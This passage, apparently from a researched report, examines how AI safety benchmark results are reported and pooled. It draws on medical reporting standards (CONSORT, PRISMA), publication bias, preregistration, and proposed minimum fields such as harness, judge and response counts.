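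One example is a test of troubleshooting in virology laboratories. OpenAI reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% when they had to choose one correct option. SecureBio, which designed the test, later used a harder version that required the models to select every correct option, and o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. An analyst who pooled o3's two scores would be averaging results from different tests, and one who used only the first version would miss o3's improvement over o1.

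Even a clearly labelled score can be unusable if the report leaves out the metric. The safety section of the example EvalCard for OLMo 2, an open model, gives a score of 80.6 on the Tülu 3 Safety benchmark but lists the metric as "N.A". Dhar and colleagues' card for Qwen3-4B-Base has no safety results.

### What checklists changed in medicine

McCaslin and colleagues cite CONSORT, the main reporting standard for randomised medical trials, as a precedent. Researchers and journal editors first published it in 1996. It combines a checklist with a diagram showing how many patients joined the trial, received each treatment, dropped out and were included in the analysis.

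The diagram would suit benchmark runs well. A tester could report that, of 500 items, the host rejected 5, the model reached the length limit on 15, the parser found no answer in another 20, and the harness scored the remaining 460. Readers could then see how much the score depends on how the missing 40 are treated.

PRISMA is the equivalent of CONSORT for systematic reviews, which collect and assess all the studies on a question. It dates from 2009, and its 2020 version has 27 items. Reviewers must explain how they searched for studies, why they excluded some and how they combined the rest. For harnesses, testers who publish a run would follow a standard like CONSORT, and analysts who pool the runs would follow one like PRISMA.

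The evidence on whether reporting standards work is encouraging but weak. In a 2012 Cochrane review of studies covering more than 16,000 trials, Lucy Turner and colleagues found that reporting was more complete in journals that endorsed CONSORT on 25 of 27 measures, but only five of the differences were statistically significant. The largest was for allocation concealment, which prevents the staff who enrol patients from knowing which treatment comes next. Trials in endorsing journals were 81% more likely to describe it adequately. However, journals chose whether to endorse CONSORT, and those that did may have had stricter editors anyway. Matthew Page and David Moher concluded in 2017 that systematic reviews still reported many PRISMA items poorly.

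Medical journals can reject papers that ignore a reporting checklist. Gringras and Salahshoor want journals to enforce their 13-item checklist, VERSIO-AI, and funders to make it a condition of grants, but neither measure would cover reports that AI developers publish on their own websites. Reuel and colleagues doubt that evaluators will fill in more forms by hand, since earlier documentation of this kind did not become common. A harness already has most of its settings in memory and could export them automatically with every score.

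### Runs that stay unpublished

Even complete reports would mislead an analyst if testers published only the results they liked. In a well-known example from medicine, Erick Turner and colleagues compared 74 antidepressant trials in the FDA's files with the published literature in 2008. The FDA had judged 38 trials positive, and 37 of those appeared in journals. Of the other 36 trials, 22 went unpublished and 11 were published with a positive conclusion.

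Developers can make their models look better by choosing what to test and report. McCaslin and colleagues describe reports that include only results with safeguards switched on, companies that tested several variants of a model to do well on particular benchmarks, and comparisons with competitors' outdated scores. Researchers who design attacks have the opposite incentive, because a high success rate makes their method look better. Pooling results from both groups would cancel these biases only if they happened to be equally strong.

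Selective reporting can make a model look safer than it is and harnesses look more alike than they are. Suppose many testers each try one model in five harnesses drawn from a population like the one in the random-effects example, and publish only the highest safe rate. The published scores would centre on about 92% instead of 86%, and the τ² estimated from them would be less than half the true value.

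Meta-analysts often use a funnel plot to look for missing studies. It shows each study's result against its standard error. Large studies should cluster near the average, and small ones should scatter evenly on both sides. If small studies with unfavourable results are missing, one side of the funnel looks empty. Cochrane advises against testing formally for this asymmetry when there are fewer than ten studies.

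Funnel plots also work poorly for benchmark runs because runs on the same items have similar precision, which leaves no large and small studies to compare, and because differences between harnesses can scatter the points more than chance does. Log-odds add a false pattern by making higher scores look less precise. In the random-effects example, the harness that scored 92% has a standard error of 0.16, while the one that scored 74% has 0.10, although both used 500 items. As a result, the plot seems to be missing some low scores even if every tester published everything.

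Testers can preregister an evaluation by publishing a plan before the run that specifies the model, items, harness version, number of attempts, scoring and treatment of unparsed responses. The plan can also state what a result would mean. In a hypothetical example from McCaslin and colleagues, a developer and an outside body agree beforehand that a score below 60% would be strong evidence against a dangerous capability. The practice is rare. No benchmark in Reuel and colleagues' collection had a link to a preregistration, and none of the three reports that Reed and colleagues checked specified what evidence would overturn its conclusions.

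A plan makes changes visible, even though it does not prevent them. Gringras and Salahshoor planned to extract data with one of OpenAI's models, but switched to a cheaper one and listed the change as a deviation. The plan for Gringras's scaffold study likewise revealed the early use of a keyword rule.

Preregistration is easier to abuse for benchmarks than for drug trials. A trial may take years, but a developer can run a benchmark in an afternoon and register the plan the next day, after seeing the results. An outside body could prevent this by keeping the test items secret until it receives the plan, at least the first time the developer uses them.

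Publishing every run would help more, but testers need trial runs to find faults, and nobody should pool a run with a broken prompt. The international network recommends documenting each round of changes. A tester could build on this by publishing all the runs, labeling each one as a trial, a faulty run or a final result, and giving reasons. If that is too much, reporting the number of runs is still useful, because a reader who knows that 92% is the best of five results will not mistake it for a typical one. Every Eval Ever can preserve this history, but only if testers submit it.

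### A minimum record for pooling

The experiments on harnesses suggest which details matter most. Some details determine what a score measures, whether it is valid and how much weight it deserves, so an analyst needs them to decide whether a run can be pooled.

| Essential field | Measured effect | Measured by |
|---|---|---|
| Model version that the service returned, and the date | An older Gemini model wrote 2,000 responses recorded under a newer model's name | Gringras |
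| Benchmark version and list of items | A rerun had no items in common with the official run | Batzner and colleagues |
| Answer format | One model's sycophancy score rose by 33 points without answer options | Gringras |
| Scaffold and its version | One model caused harm on 28% of tasks in one scaffold and 77% in another | Feng and colleagues |
| Attempts per item, and how the harness combined them | Counting any success in four attempts raised scores by 18 to 20 points | Huang |
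| Parser or judge, with its instructions and cut-off | Five scoring procedures labelled between 12% and 97% of the same responses unsafe | Khan and Hadfield-Menell |
| Numbers of safe, unsafe, unparsed, cut-off and failed responses | A score of 100% came from two parsed responses out of 1,000 | Berriche and colleagues |

*Fields without which an analyst cannot safely pool a run.*

The counts in the last row give the sample size, which determines the chance variance. An analyst can also use them to apply the same rule for unparsed responses to every run and to detect many broken runs, such as one in which the host rejected most requests.

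Other fields in a report are needed to explain why valid runs differ. Without them, an analyst can calculate the average result and the heterogeneity across runs, but cannot test moderators or correct for known errors.

| Explanatory field | Measured effect | Measured by |
|---|---|---|
| Full prompts, including the scaffold's | Changing the type of prompt moved the most sensitive model's score by 40 points | Berriche and colleagues |
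| Response limit and stopping rules | Raising the limit from 8 to 1,024 tokens raised a score from 0.1% to 93.2% | Verma |
| Reasoning mode | With a limit of 256 tokens, switching it on cut a score from 51.6% to 8.4% | Verma |
| Host and route | The parser failed on 3.0% of responses by one route and 0.6% by two others | Gringras |
| Judge's error rates for each model | One judge caught 92% of one model's harmful responses and 4% of another's | Song and colleagues |

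*Fields that help explain differences between runs.*

The response limit has the largest effect in either table, but it is not an essential field. It affected results by cutting responses off, and the count of cut-off responses already shows this. An analyst can use that count to exclude an affected run, but needs the limit to explain what went wrong.

A judge's error rates are in the second table because requiring them from everyone would exclude most testers. In the earlier example, estimating the true rate for a single model took 200 human labels. An analyst needs the error rates to pool unsafe rates from different judges, but can do without them if every run used the same judge or if the responses are available for rescoring.

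The remaining fields are useful but rarely determine whether results can be pooled. Temperature is one of these fields when a test scores single responses, since Wang and colleagues found that it had no significant effect on accuracy, but it becomes essential when a test counts any success across many attempts. Hardware and random seeds help someone repeat a run exactly, while cost and running time help with planning. Human scores help readers understand what a result means but do not affect how it is combined with others. These rankings come from particular models and benchmarks, and new experiments could change them.

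### Item-level responses

Reporting results for each item would improve the record more than any other addition. Even without the text, a list of items and their verdicts is enough to make paired comparisons of harnesses and estimate the variance due to each condition. In its work on statistical models, NIST used item-level results to estimate each question's difficulty.

An analyst who has the full responses can score them again with a different method. The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA), an American civil rights organisation, tested language models that recommend homes to buyers. NFHA's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) describes the risk that a company withdraws the model a tester uses as a judge. A tester who had stored the responses could score both old and new runs with a replacement judge, so the old results would stay usable.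 NFHA's staff also read the raw data and found faulty prompts and invented facts that the automated scoring had missed.

Stored responses do not prove which model wrote them, and they cannot turn a multiple-choice test into an open-ended one. A tester who publishes them still needs to record the model version, the date and the reason each response ended.

### Cost, secrecy and hazardous content

Most of the fields take little work to record because they are settings that the harness can write to a file, and McCaslin and colleagues found that a few sentences were enough for many of STREAM's criteria. Storage is rarely a problem, since 500 responses of 500 words each take up about 1.5 megabytes. Agents' logs can be far larger, and somebody has to remove passwords and personal data from them. A small group could reasonably publish the essential fields and item verdicts and keep the rest available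 on request.

A stronger objection is that developers may want to keep their prompts and scaffolds secret, and that publishing the items of a private benchmark would let others train on them. But an analyst often needs only a category, such as "multiple choice" or "agent with tools". To show whether two runs used the same prompt, testers could publish a cryptographic hash of each prompt, which is a short code calculated from the text. Matching hashes mean, for practical purposes, that the prompts are identical, and nobody can reconstruct a long prompt from its hash. If the hashes don't match, however, an analyst can't tell from them how the prompts differ.

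Some responses are too dangerous to publish. A test of biological weapons knowledge may produce working instructions, and even a list of verdicts could show attackers which requests succeed. McCaslin and colleagues would let developers leave sensitive details out of a report if they share those details with an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, which then adds a statement to the report.

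For pooling, the institute would need to publish the category for each field and the counts of safe, unsafe and unparsed responses, because a statement that it has seen the details would give the analyst no values to enter in the codebook. It could also hold the responses, run an analyst's judge on them and release only the totals. To compare runs item by item, it could match the items internally and publish how many items drew unsafe responses in both runs, in only one or in neither. Analysts would have to trust the institute's work, and developers would have to give the same institute access to all their runs.
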